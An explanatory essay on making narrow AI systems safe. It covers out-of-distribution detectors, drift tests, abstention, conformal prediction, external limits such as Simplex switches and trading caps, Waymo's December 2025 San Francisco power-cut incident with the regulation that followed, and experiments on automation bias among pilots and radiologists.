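A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from an input to the closest training examples, so it requires no assumption about how the data is distributed. A detector based on *reconstruction error* uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress training inputs and rebuild them. If the rebuilt input differs greatly from the original, the original is probably unlike anything in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reports that reconstruction error is less accurate for inputs near the edge of the training data, which are often the ones an operator most needs to judge.

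### Good scores and false alarms

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the same area under the curve that Zech and colleagues used for the pneumonia networks. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Another common measure is the false-alarm rate at 95 percent detection, which is the share of familiar inputs the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95 percent of unfamiliar ones. Some papers instead report the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones.

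None of these measures depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, but the value of an alarm does. The load forecaster's monitor, with 95 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms, was right in about one alarm in six when one day in a hundred was outside the domain. If only 1 input in 1,000 is outside, the probability that an alarm is right falls to

(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.019.

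Only about 1.9 percent of alarms, or one in 54, are right. With the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095 percent before half the alarms were right. Systems that run more often also raise false alarms more often. A load forecaster that runs once a day would raise one about every three weeks, but a camera that takes ten pictures a second would raise one every two seconds.

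### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a detector with no false alarms would miss many errors. Guérin and colleagues showed this by simulating a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of which dataset each picture came from. They paired each of three familiar datasets with nine unfamiliar ones and tested two networks on all 27 pairs. The unfamiliar datasets contained pictures of new kinds of object, altered versions of familiar pictures, or *adversarial* pictures, which are changed slightly to fool the network.

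When the unfamiliar pictures showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector caught less than 93 percent of the network's errors in the median experiment. It missed the errors the network made on familiar pictures. It did worse with altered and adversarial pictures, where it also rejected many that the network had classified correctly.

These figures are probably too favorable, because benchmarks contain a far larger share of unfamiliar inputs than most systems meet. Suppose a classifier gets 6 percent of familiar inputs wrong and every unfamiliar one. A perfect OOD detector would catch 94 percent of the errors if half the inputs were unfamiliar, but only 1.6 percent if 1 in 1,000 were.

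Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches. When they compared six monitors, the ranking changed with the test used. They also found that developers can improve a monitor with little effort by fitting it only on training examples that the network gets right. For one monitor, this raised the share of errors caught from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were correct.

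But a person may want to know that an input is unfamiliar even if the model handles it correctly. If nobody has tested the load forecaster above 40 °C, one good forecast at 42 °C gives little reason to trust the next. An OOD alarm can also prompt developers to collect more data before errors begin.

### What examples of the familiar can teach

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove that in some settings no method can learn OOD detection, and they identify a condition it must meet to be learnable. They use the theory of probably approximately correct learning, in which a task is learnable if some method, given enough examples, is very likely to come close to the best possible performance.

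As an informal example, suppose the utility has records only of ordinary days. Its detector has to accept some days that are not in the records, or it would reject almost everything. The utility cannot tell from the records whether any of those days is dangerous. Adding records of dangerous days would still not help the detector notice the effect of heat pumps, because they leave the weather and calendar inputs unchanged.

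These theorems do not rule out useful detectors. Fang and colleagues point out that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability. Roughly, the stricter definition requires one number of examples to be enough for every problem of a given type, while the weaker one lets the number depend on the problem. Even if detection is learnable in this weaker sense, a utility might not know whether its five years of records are enough.

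Another way to get positive results is to assume more about the data. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) assumes that the features of each class follow a multivariate normal distribution and derives a detection score from that model, so its guarantees depend on how well the features fit that assumption.

### The critique of 2025

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that the usual methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs measure the wrong thing. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns features that separate cats from dogs, and its probabilities reflect how much better one label fits than the other. Its training doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes both animals from an aeroplane.

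In one test, a network trained to classify pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95 percent accuracy. When the network was then given pictures of dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and a Mahalanobis detector scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Detectors based on class scores mistook familiar pictures for unfamiliar ones and unfamiliar pictures for familiar ones. Some familiar photographs show several objects, so more than one label could fit. The detectors could hardly separate these from unfamiliar pictures (AUROC about 0.6). The networks' confidence was as high for pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of their classes, as for familiar pictures. Across 14 networks, detectors set to accept 95 percent of familiar pictures also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones.

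The results were even worse for a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its detectors accepted more than 90 percent of the examples from each of two other datasets. But one of those datasets, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have judged many of its examples correctly, and accepting those would not be a failure by Guérin and colleagues' standard.

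Li and colleagues also tested common remedies:

- Training a network to be unsure about a collection of outliers improved detection on most benchmarks. But it reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered pictures of familiar objects.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for things like the examples in it. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice.
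- *Ensembles*, which combine several models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty, can become less useful with more data. The models increasingly agree about familiar inputs without learning anything about unfamiliar ones.
- Larger networks did better, but progress was slow on the hardest pictures.

To estimate how much a larger network could help, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Even with their largest network, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong because the classifier was linear and a more flexible one might separate some of the remaining pictures.

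Another approach is to estimate directly how probable each input is in the training data. Li and colleagues object that an improbable input can still come from the same distribution as the training data. Their example uses two bell curves, illustrated here with temperatures. Familiar days average 20 °C and unfamiliar days 30 °C, both with a standard deviation of 5 °C. A detector with a perfect model of familiar days rates 10 °C and 30 °C as equally suspicious, because both are equally rare among familiar days. Its AUROC is 0.86. A detector that only ranks days by temperature, with hotter days more suspicious, scores 0.92.

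The thermometer works better because somebody knew that the danger was heat, which illustrates the safety engineers' argument. The example also weakens the case for elaborate probability models. Li and colleagues found the same effect in a real network. Detection of unfamiliar inputs improved when they made a bell-curve model of the network's features fit the familiar data less closely.

Their critique is most damaging for people who want to recognise new kinds of input, and matters less to those who want to catch errors. When a network gives two labels similar scores, its answer is more likely to be wrong, so a warning is useful even if the picture is familiar. The dogs are a problem for both purposes, because none of the network's labels fits them and its features give almost no warning.

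### What defenders say

Hodge and colleagues reviewed out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods for autonomous systems in October 2025 and still consider them vital, but they do not rely on one detector to make a system safe. Before release, a detector can reveal gaps in the training data or show that the operational design domain needs to change. During use, it works alongside checks on sensors, software and outputs. They want developers to set measurable requirements, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

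Hodge and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They warn that a detector can be right 99 percent of the time and still allow serious hazards, and that a system may handle an unfamiliar input safely. They found little work that verifies these detectors in safety-critical domains. In one comparison they cite, no method was best on every dataset, though using the highest class probability, the oldest method here, did best overall.

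Their review includes a more hopeful result. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text together, was over 90 percent accurate at detecting unfamiliar pictures that closely resembled familiar ones, but the researchers had to give it the names of the unfamiliar classes. This method is useful when people can guess what might turn up, such as animals on a runway, but like an ODD, it depends on a written list.

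Detectors have also continued to improve on benchmarks. *SCOPED* (Barkley and Culbertson, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which learns to generate data by removing noise step by step. Li and colleagues had found that such a model's usual error measure can fail badly as a detector. SCOPED instead uses the direction in which an input would have to change to become more typical, and how quickly that direction varies nearby. Barkley and Culbertson report that it beats most other diffusion-based detectors and comes close to the best, while running the model about a tenth as often. They also used it to detect changes in robot-control tasks.

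This reduces the computation needed to check every input, which matters for a camera or a robot. But an operator can't tell from a detector's high benchmark rank how many errors it will catch at a false-alarm rate that staff can tolerate.

Some researchers combine the two approaches. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's parking car measures rain, fog, light and speed. They feed these measurements, along with uncertainty about the model and its data, into a probabilistic network that estimates how likely the car is to behave correctly and how uncertain that estimate is. Confidence can then fall gradually as fog thickens, before the fog reaches a fixed limit. The estimate still depends on which conditions the engineers included.

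### Drift across many inputs

Some changes cannot be detected from a single input. If summers become slightly warmer, each day may still look ordinary, even though the days together differ clearly from the training data. *Drift tests* therefore compare a batch of recent inputs with older ones.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max_x |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|,

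where F(x) is the share of values at or below x. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve and its average rises by half a standard deviation. A monitor that flags the most extreme 1 percent of old values will now flag 2 percent of new ones, a change that nobody would notice from a few inputs. The gap D between the two distributions is about 0.20. With a large set of old values and 100 new ones, a D above about 0.136 is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, so the test will usually detect the change.

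Hodge and colleagues also describe the Cramér–von Mises test, which uses the gaps between two distributions across their whole range, not only the largest gap. *Control charts* plot a measure over time and raise an alarm when it moves outside its normal variation. Factories have long used them to distinguish the effects of machine wear from ordinary differences between products.

Batch tests can be slow because they need many inputs. A hospital might collect 100 X-rays in a day, but a daily load forecaster needs more than three months to collect 100 inputs. Weather also persists from one day to the next, so 100 days contain less information than 100 independent measurements, and an ordinary warm spell can look like lasting change. Comparing July with January would produce an alarm every year. A utility that tested 20 measurements each month at the 5 percent level would expect one false alarm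 a month even if nothing had changed.

A change in the inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's answers to get worse. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers and other publications, explains that people watch for drift in inputs and predictions because the true answers are often unavailable while a system is running. Drift is then a proxy for lost accuracy, and monitoring it would miss the effect of heat pumps, which need not change the weather or the forecasts.

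The utility can avoid the proxy, because it learns the true demand a day later and can chart its forecasting errors directly. The chart would show the effect of heat pumps within a few cold evenings, whether or not any inputs had changed. A hospital may have to wait days to learn which patients developed sepsis, and a police force may never learn whether a face search returned the right person. Drift tests are more useful when the correct answer is known late or never, but they are also harder to check.

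### A trial that could settle it

Benchmarks cannot settle the dispute, because their designers choose how many unfamiliar inputs to include and what they look like. A better test would run all the monitors silently on a system in real use. For the runway detector, pilots would land as usual while the system analysed pictures from the aircraft. Satellite positioning and a runway survey would later show where the model had been wrong, including in pictures that no monitor had flagged.

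Load forecasting would be a cheaper place to start. Over three years, 100 utilities would produce 109,500 daily forecasts. If 1 in 1,000 fell on a day outside the domain, there would be about 110 such forecasts, though neighbouring utilities would share some of the same weather. Each utility would write down its ODD and fix its monitors' thresholds before the trial began. Every monitor would be allowed the same number of alarms, say five a year, so that none could score well by rejecting everything.

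The utilities would then count how many of the forecasts with costly errors each monitor flagged. If the written limits caught as many as the learned detectors, the detectors would add little to a good list of conditions. If the detectors caught errors on days that no list covered, the statistical researchers would have the evidence they now lack. The utilities should also include a monitor that picks five days a year at random, since two of the three runway monitors barely beat random selection.

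## Whether the errors can be bounded in advance

Until somebody runs such a trial, a utility can't count on a monitor to catch each bad forecast on the day, but it may be able to set limits beforehand. It could try to bound how often the forecaster is wrong, for example to one day in ten, or how much harm a wrong forecast can do. A bound on frequency holds only if future days resemble past ones in some stated way. A bound on harm depends instead on whatever enforces it, such as a relay or an exchange's rules, so it can hold even on a day unlike any before.

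### Abstention

A system makes fewer errors if it refuses to answer when it is likely to be wrong. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when such *abstention* pays. If a wrong answer costs c_w and an abstention costs c_a, answering input x has an expected cost of c_w × P(wrong | x). The system should therefore answer only if

P(wrong | x) ≤ c_a / c_w.

One version of the load forecaster predicts only whether demand will exceed a power station's capacity. If a wrong answer costs the utility 10 units and a forecast by hand costs 1, including the cost of the staff's own mistakes, then under Chow's rule the program should abstain whenever its chance of error is above 10 percent. In the table, that chance is 1 percent on 600 days, 5 percent on 250, 15 percent on 100 and 40 percent on 50.

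| Policy | Days answered | Expected errors | Error rate on answered days | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every day | 1,000 | 53.5 | 5.4% | 535 |
| Abstain on the 40% days | 950 | 33.5 | 3.5% | 385 |
| Abstain on the 15% and 40% days | 850 | 18.5 | 2.2% | 335 |
| Answer only the 1% days | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 460 |

Chow's rule gives the third policy, which is the cheapest. The last policy has the lowest error rate, but under it the utility pays staff to forecast 250 days that the program would have forecast correctly 95 percent of the time.

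The rule requires the true chance of error, and a model outside its domain may estimate it wrongly. Suppose that on 20 of the 50 worst days the program estimates its chance of error at 1 percent when it is actually 40 percent. It then answers on those days too, and the error rate on answered days rises to 3.0 percent, while the rate calculated from the program's own estimates is 2.1 percent.

### Conformal prediction

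*Conformal prediction* needs no trustworthy probabilities from the model. It turns each forecast into a range and guarantees how often the range will contain the truth. In the simplest version, *split* conformal prediction, the utility sets aside 99 calibration days that it did not use for training and records the size of the forecaster's error on each:

s_i = |y_i − f(x_i)|.

It sorts these errors and takes the 90th smallest, h, which might be 329 megawatts. Its forecast for the next day is the range from f(x) − h to f(x) + h.

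To see why this works, add the new day's unknown error, s₁₀₀, to the other 99. Suppose the 100 days are *exchangeable*, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Then, leaving ties aside, s₁₀₀ is as likely to be the smallest of the 100 errors as the second smallest, the third, or the largest. The truth falls inside the range exactly when s₁₀₀ ≤ h. This happens when at most 89 calibration errors are smaller than s₁₀₀, so that it ranks between 1st and 90th. These are 90 of 100 equally likely ranks, so

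P(f(x) − h ≤ y ≤ f(x) + h) = 90/100.

For n calibration cases and an error target α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The range then contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α. Statisticians call this probability *coverage*. The proof requires no assumptions about the model, so the guarantee also holds for a poor forecaster, but the ranges are wider.

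The 90 percent is an average over all the sets of calibration days the utility could have drawn, but it has only one. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) points out that when there are many calibration cases, the ranges fall short of their target for about half of the possible sets. With 99 days, the coverage for a particular set typically differs from 90 percent by about three percentage points. The 90 percent is also an average over new days. If one day in ten is hot, ranges that contain the true value on 95 percent of mild days and 45 percent of hot days still meet the target.

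The guarantee relies on every rank being equally likely, and it fails when new days differ from the calibration days in a way that makes high ranks more common. Suppose the calibration errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 200 megawatts, which puts h near 329. If hot weather doubles the spread, the range contains the actual demand on only 59 percent of hot days. If heat pumps raise evening demand by 600 megawatts and the spread stays the same, the figure is 9 percent. The announced range is 658 megawatts wide in every case, so the control room cannot detect the drop from its width.

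### Corrections for changed conditions

A weighted version of the method uses the importance weights w(x) = q(x)/p(x), which make old data resemble new data. According to *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025), calibration case i receives the share

w(x_i) / (w(x₁) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)),

and the new case receives w(x) divided by the same total. Nobody knows the new case's error yet, so the method treats it as infinite. The threshold is the smallest error at which the shares add up to 90 percent. If the new case's own share is more than 10 percent, no finite threshold exists and the range is infinite, which amounts to abstention.

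Suppose half of next summer's days will be hot. If 5 of the 99 calibration days were hot, each hot day has a weight of 0.5/(5/99) = 9.9. The calibration weights add up to 99, so a new hot day has 9.9/108.9 ≈ 9.1 percent of the total weight and gets a finite range. If only 4 were hot, a new hot day has 11.1 percent and gets no finite range.

*KMM-CP* (2026) restates the theorem behind this method, which Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019. Like other importance weighting, the method works only for covariate shift, and only if the old conditions include every kind of input found in use. It also requires correct weights.

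*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes handling gradual change by giving recent calibration cases more weight. This helps only if recent cases resemble future cases more than older ones do, so it offers little protection against a sudden change such as a lockdown.

An adaptive rule that Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021 changes the error target after each result instead:

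α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − m_t).

Here m_t is 1 if the range missed the truth on day t and 0 if it did not, and γ sets how quickly the target moves. With α = 10 percent and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers the working target from 10 to 8.2 percent, which widens the next range, and a success raises it to 10.2. Adding up the changes over N days and rearranging gives

average miss rate = α + (α₁ − α_(N+1)) / (γN).

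The working target cannot move far outside the interval from 0 to 1, because the range becomes infinite below 0 and empty above 1. The last term therefore shrinks as N grows, even if the weather and the customers change completely. The formula guarantees that the miss rate will be within 1.3 percentage points of the target after ten years, but only within 12.6 points after one. The utility must also learn the true demand before it issues the next range. Even then, if the working target starts at 10 percent, the ranges could miss on the first six days of a heat wave before becoming infinite.

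### Tests on shifted data

In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested 12 methods, four of them conformal, of producing ranges meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time. They used seven engineering datasets, and their hardest tests used conditions that were rare or absent in the training data. For a power plant, they trained on the coolest three quarters of the hours and predicted output in the hottest quarter. For a low-priced air-quality sensor, they trained on records from before December and predicted carbon monoxide levels through the winter.

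On new cases that resembled the training data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6 percent of cases in every dataset. On the hardest tests, average coverage for the 11 methods that always give a finite range fell to between 40 and 75 percent. Lawal and colleagues detected no systematic difference in how these methods ranked, though a comparison across seven datasets has little statistical power. Some ranges reached full coverage by growing to twice the spread of values in the data, which makes them useless for planning.

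The remaining method, a weighted conformal one, abstained on 85 percent of the hardest cases on average, and on 98 percent in the five datasets where the new conditions lay entirely outside the training range. The researchers call this a legitimate safety response. The method was still not reliable, because on one dataset, on the strength of old concrete, it covered only 67 percent of the few cases it answered. It had a different weakness with the air-quality sensor, whose winter readings mostly lay within the range of earlier ones even though cold weather and ageing had changed what a given reading meant. Because the inputs resembled earlier ones, the method could go on answering without a valid guarantee.

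Results are better under milder shifts. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested an image classifier in 100 environments that mixed 26 domains in different proportions. Three adaptive methods met their coverage target in all 100, while the standard method missed it in some. These environments changed how common each domain was but introduced no new domain.

Some researchers also try to correct for changes in how inputs relate to answers. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, uses new inputs, without their answers, to estimate the change. When the assumed form of the change was right and the inputs were informative, correcting the model's predictions as well as the weights shortened the ranges by about 30 percent. In other simulations the same correction greatly reduced coverage, and on real data it did not consistently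 help. A utility cannot check the assumed form until true answers arrive.

### What a clean test record proves

Engineers can also test a system many times and count its failures. Suppose it passes n independent trials without one. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

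After 300 days without a failure, the utility can say with 95 percent confidence that the forecaster fails on no more than about 1 percent of days. Rarer failures take much longer to rule out. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years.

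The bound applies only to the conditions tested. If 30 of 3,000 error-free days were hot, the bound is 0.1 percent for that mix of days but about 10 percent for hot days alone. If no day was above 40 °C, the record provides no bound for days that hot. Hodge and colleagues likewise treat safety claims in general as conditional on the operational design domain.

The trials must also be independent. If a thousand self-driving cars cross junctions safely on the same sunny afternoon, they all share the same conditions, and their success doesn't show how they would handle bad weather or a power cut. If developers retrain the model, the count should start again, unless they can show that the change doesn't affect the failures in question.

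### Limits that hold when the model is wrong

A bound on harm avoids these problems if it does not depend on the model. In the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs a machine while a simpler, verified one stands by. A separate switch hands control to the simple one before the machine reaches a state it cannot recover from. For example, a car moving at 8 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 8²/(2 × 5) = 6.4 metres to stop. If the switch checks the distance to an obstacle every tenth of a second, it must trigger braking at 7.2 metres, because the car can travel 0.8 metres between checks. If the complex controller is a learned model, its errors then cannot make the car hit a stationary obstacle, provided that the car never exceeds 8 metres per second and the sensor, the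 switch and the brakes work.

A safety limit can easily end up depending on the learned component it is meant to guard against. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance describe a parking car whose emergency brake acts only when the car's learned object detector reports an obstacle within a critical distance, so the brake does not act if the detector misses a pedestrian. A distance sensor wired directly to the brake would be more independent, though it would have faults of its own.

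Markets use caps on the size of orders and bands on prices. Suppose the trade-execution program has a million shares to sell at about $40. A separate system at the firm rejects any order above 1,000 shares, accepts no more than 20 orders a minute, and refuses to sell below $38. Staff need up to ten minutes to stop a misbehaving program. In that time it can sell at most

10 × 20 × 1,000 = 200,000 shares,

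at no more than $2 below the starting price, so the worst loss on the sales is $400,000. With no limits, it could sell the whole million for a cent each and lose almost $40 million. The calculation never mentions how the program decides what to sell.

The worst-case loss depends heavily on the reference price. If the system reset its floor each minute to 5 percent below the latest price, the floor could sink to $40 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ $23.95 after ten minutes, and the worst loss would be about $1.9 million. With a fixed floor, however, the firm may be left holding shares that keep falling. The limit also has to be able to stop trading, which the $2 million limit at Knight Capital could not do. Even then, it bounds one firm's loss on its sales but not the fall in the market, because five hundred firms that each respect the same cap could sell 100 million shares in those ten minutes.

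Grids have physical protection. A relay disconnects a line when the current passes a set value, whatever the control-room software shows. If a bad forecast leaves too few power stations running, the grid's frequency drops, and other relays cut off blocks of customers until supply matches demand. The forecaster's error at 42 °C might then leave some districts without power for a few hours instead of blacking out the whole region. But when a relay disconnects a line, the other lines have to carry its load, as happened in the 2003 blackout.

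### The San Francisco power cut

When a Waymo driverless taxi is unsure what to do, it stops and asks a remote assistant, which works well for one car. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than usual and a backlog formed.

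Waymo (2026) gave the state's Public Utilities Commission more detail. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point. They had no notable trouble in the first hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96 percent of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

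The city's account is harsher. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of two hours and 36 minutes on hold. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, because cars that had stopped taking passengers were still on the street. The agency acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

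No single car had clearly left its domain, since Waymo designed the cars to handle dark traffic signals. According to Fortune (2025), the safety engineer Philip Koopman saw no apparent software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure". The arrangement for remote help could not handle the conditions.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each of 829 cars needs an assistant 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. On average about eight need help at once, with a standard deviation of about three, so 20 assistants are enough on practically any evening. If a power cut raises the share to 10 percent for every car, about 83 need help at once and most have to wait. Testing one car at a time would never reveal the shortage. Waiting cars can also block one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of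 the taxis were blocking others, and that freeing them may be difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

Stopping limited the harm a car could do by wrongly driving into a junction, but not the harm to a patient waiting for an ambulance. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Marking an area reduces the assistants' workload by leaving more decisions to the cars' software. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the software can handle them. If none did any harm, the rule of 3/n would put the rate of harmful crossings below about 1 in 2,300. But all the crossings took place during one power cut in one city, and assistants had confirmed some of them.

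KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that a Waymo director said at a March 2026 hearing that the company could increase remote assistance to meet demand. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Backup staff would help only if they could take over before a long queue of requests built up and did not depend on the network that had failed.

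California's regulators chose limits imposed from outside the cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* requires companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and lets local officials close an area to driverless cars electronically. The cars must leave within two minutes, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. But a car stuck behind another stuck car can't leave. CDLLife reports that the department can also restrict the size of a fleet, which limits how many cars can block the streets at once, whatever caused them to fail.

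The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Waymo cars were part of another traffic jam during that year's Fourth of July celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies.

### What strict limits cost

A developer might object that any system is safe if it hardly ever runs. The weighted method that abstained on 98 percent of unfamiliar cases gave engineers almost nothing to use in a heat wave, when they most needed a prediction. California also limited Waymo's service on November 11, 2026, when it barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*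 reports that an earlier restriction and earlier corrections had not prevented the latest incidents. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, the ban could significantly change the routes, length and price of rides. It may also move some risk elsewhere, since passengers will travel on city streets or in cars with human drivers, where accidents also happen.

The strength of the objection depends on how much of a system's intended work the limit blocks. Suppose the caps on the trade-execution program cost its firm $100,000 a year in slower sales. They reduce the worst loss from almost $40 million to $400,000, so they pay for themselves if such a failure would otherwise happen more than once in about 400 years. To show by testing that it happens less often, the firm would need about 1,200 years without a failure. It could pool the records of 1,200 firms over one year, but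 only if their failures were independent, and the Flash Crash is a reason to doubt that. The firm should keep the caps, because it can't get the evidence that would justify removing them.

The evidence is easier to collect for the freeway ban. Regulators could compare injuries and delays per trip with and without freeways, and count the trips that people give up or make by other means. Waymo says it will continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, who can record each time they have to intervene. If the state would accept one incursion per 1,000 construction zones, about 3,000 consecutive zones without an incursion or an intervention to prevent one would show with 95 percent confidence that the cars meet that standard. The tests would have to use the same software throughout and cover zones as varied as those the cars will meet in service, at night and in rain as well as on clear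 days.

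## Whether a human check catches the errors

Specialists in Waymo's freeway tests sit behind the wheel so they can step in when the software goes wrong. Many narrow systems also rely on a person to catch errors. A radiologist looks at the mammogram as well as the program's rating, and a detective looks at the faces a facial recognition search returns before anyone makes an arrest. Companies and officials often argue that this person makes the system safe, because a human reviewer will notice when the system is operating outside its intended domain.

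To catch an error, a reviewer has to check the output against something else and overrule the system when the two conflict. Bainbridge expected people to be bad at this monitoring. Experimenters have since tested that prediction, often under conditions that favour the reviewer, with the evidence needed to catch each error in plain view.

### Flying with an unreliable assistant

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss what it fails to flag. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that measured both errors. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Over eight flights they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half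 of the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. It did not announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The figure of 6.0 follows from the other figures by subtraction.

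| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics: Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students using a computer aid missed 41 percent of the events it didn't announce, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, but they still did better overall because it was usually right.

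Whether an aid like this helps depends on how often it fails. Here it added about 0.127 correct responses per event when it was right and cost about 0.516 when it was wrong. If it fails on a share r of events, the gain and the loss cancel when

0.516 × r = 0.127 × (1 − r), which gives r ≈ 0.20.

If the aid had failed on more than about one event in five, the students would have done better without it. This assumes that they would have relied on a worse aid just as much, though they might have noticed if it was very bad. But the calculation shows how a system can improve people's work inside its domain and harm it outside, even when the same people check it in both.

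The students followed the aid when it contradicted gauges they knew to be accurate, even though they underrated it. On average, they guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent.

Professionals make the same mistake. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

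### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a similar experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

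| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Like the load forecaster's 297 good days, the ten good suggestions gave the radiologists a record that no longer applied when the errors began. The size of the fall may not be the same in hospitals, though, because the study did not use a real product, and a program on sale would probably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. The table also compares only wrong suggestions with right ones, so we can't tell from it how well these radiologists would have read the same images alone.

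*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without a program's markings. Some markings pointed to aneurysms (bulges in an artery) that did not exist. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the program, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the program.

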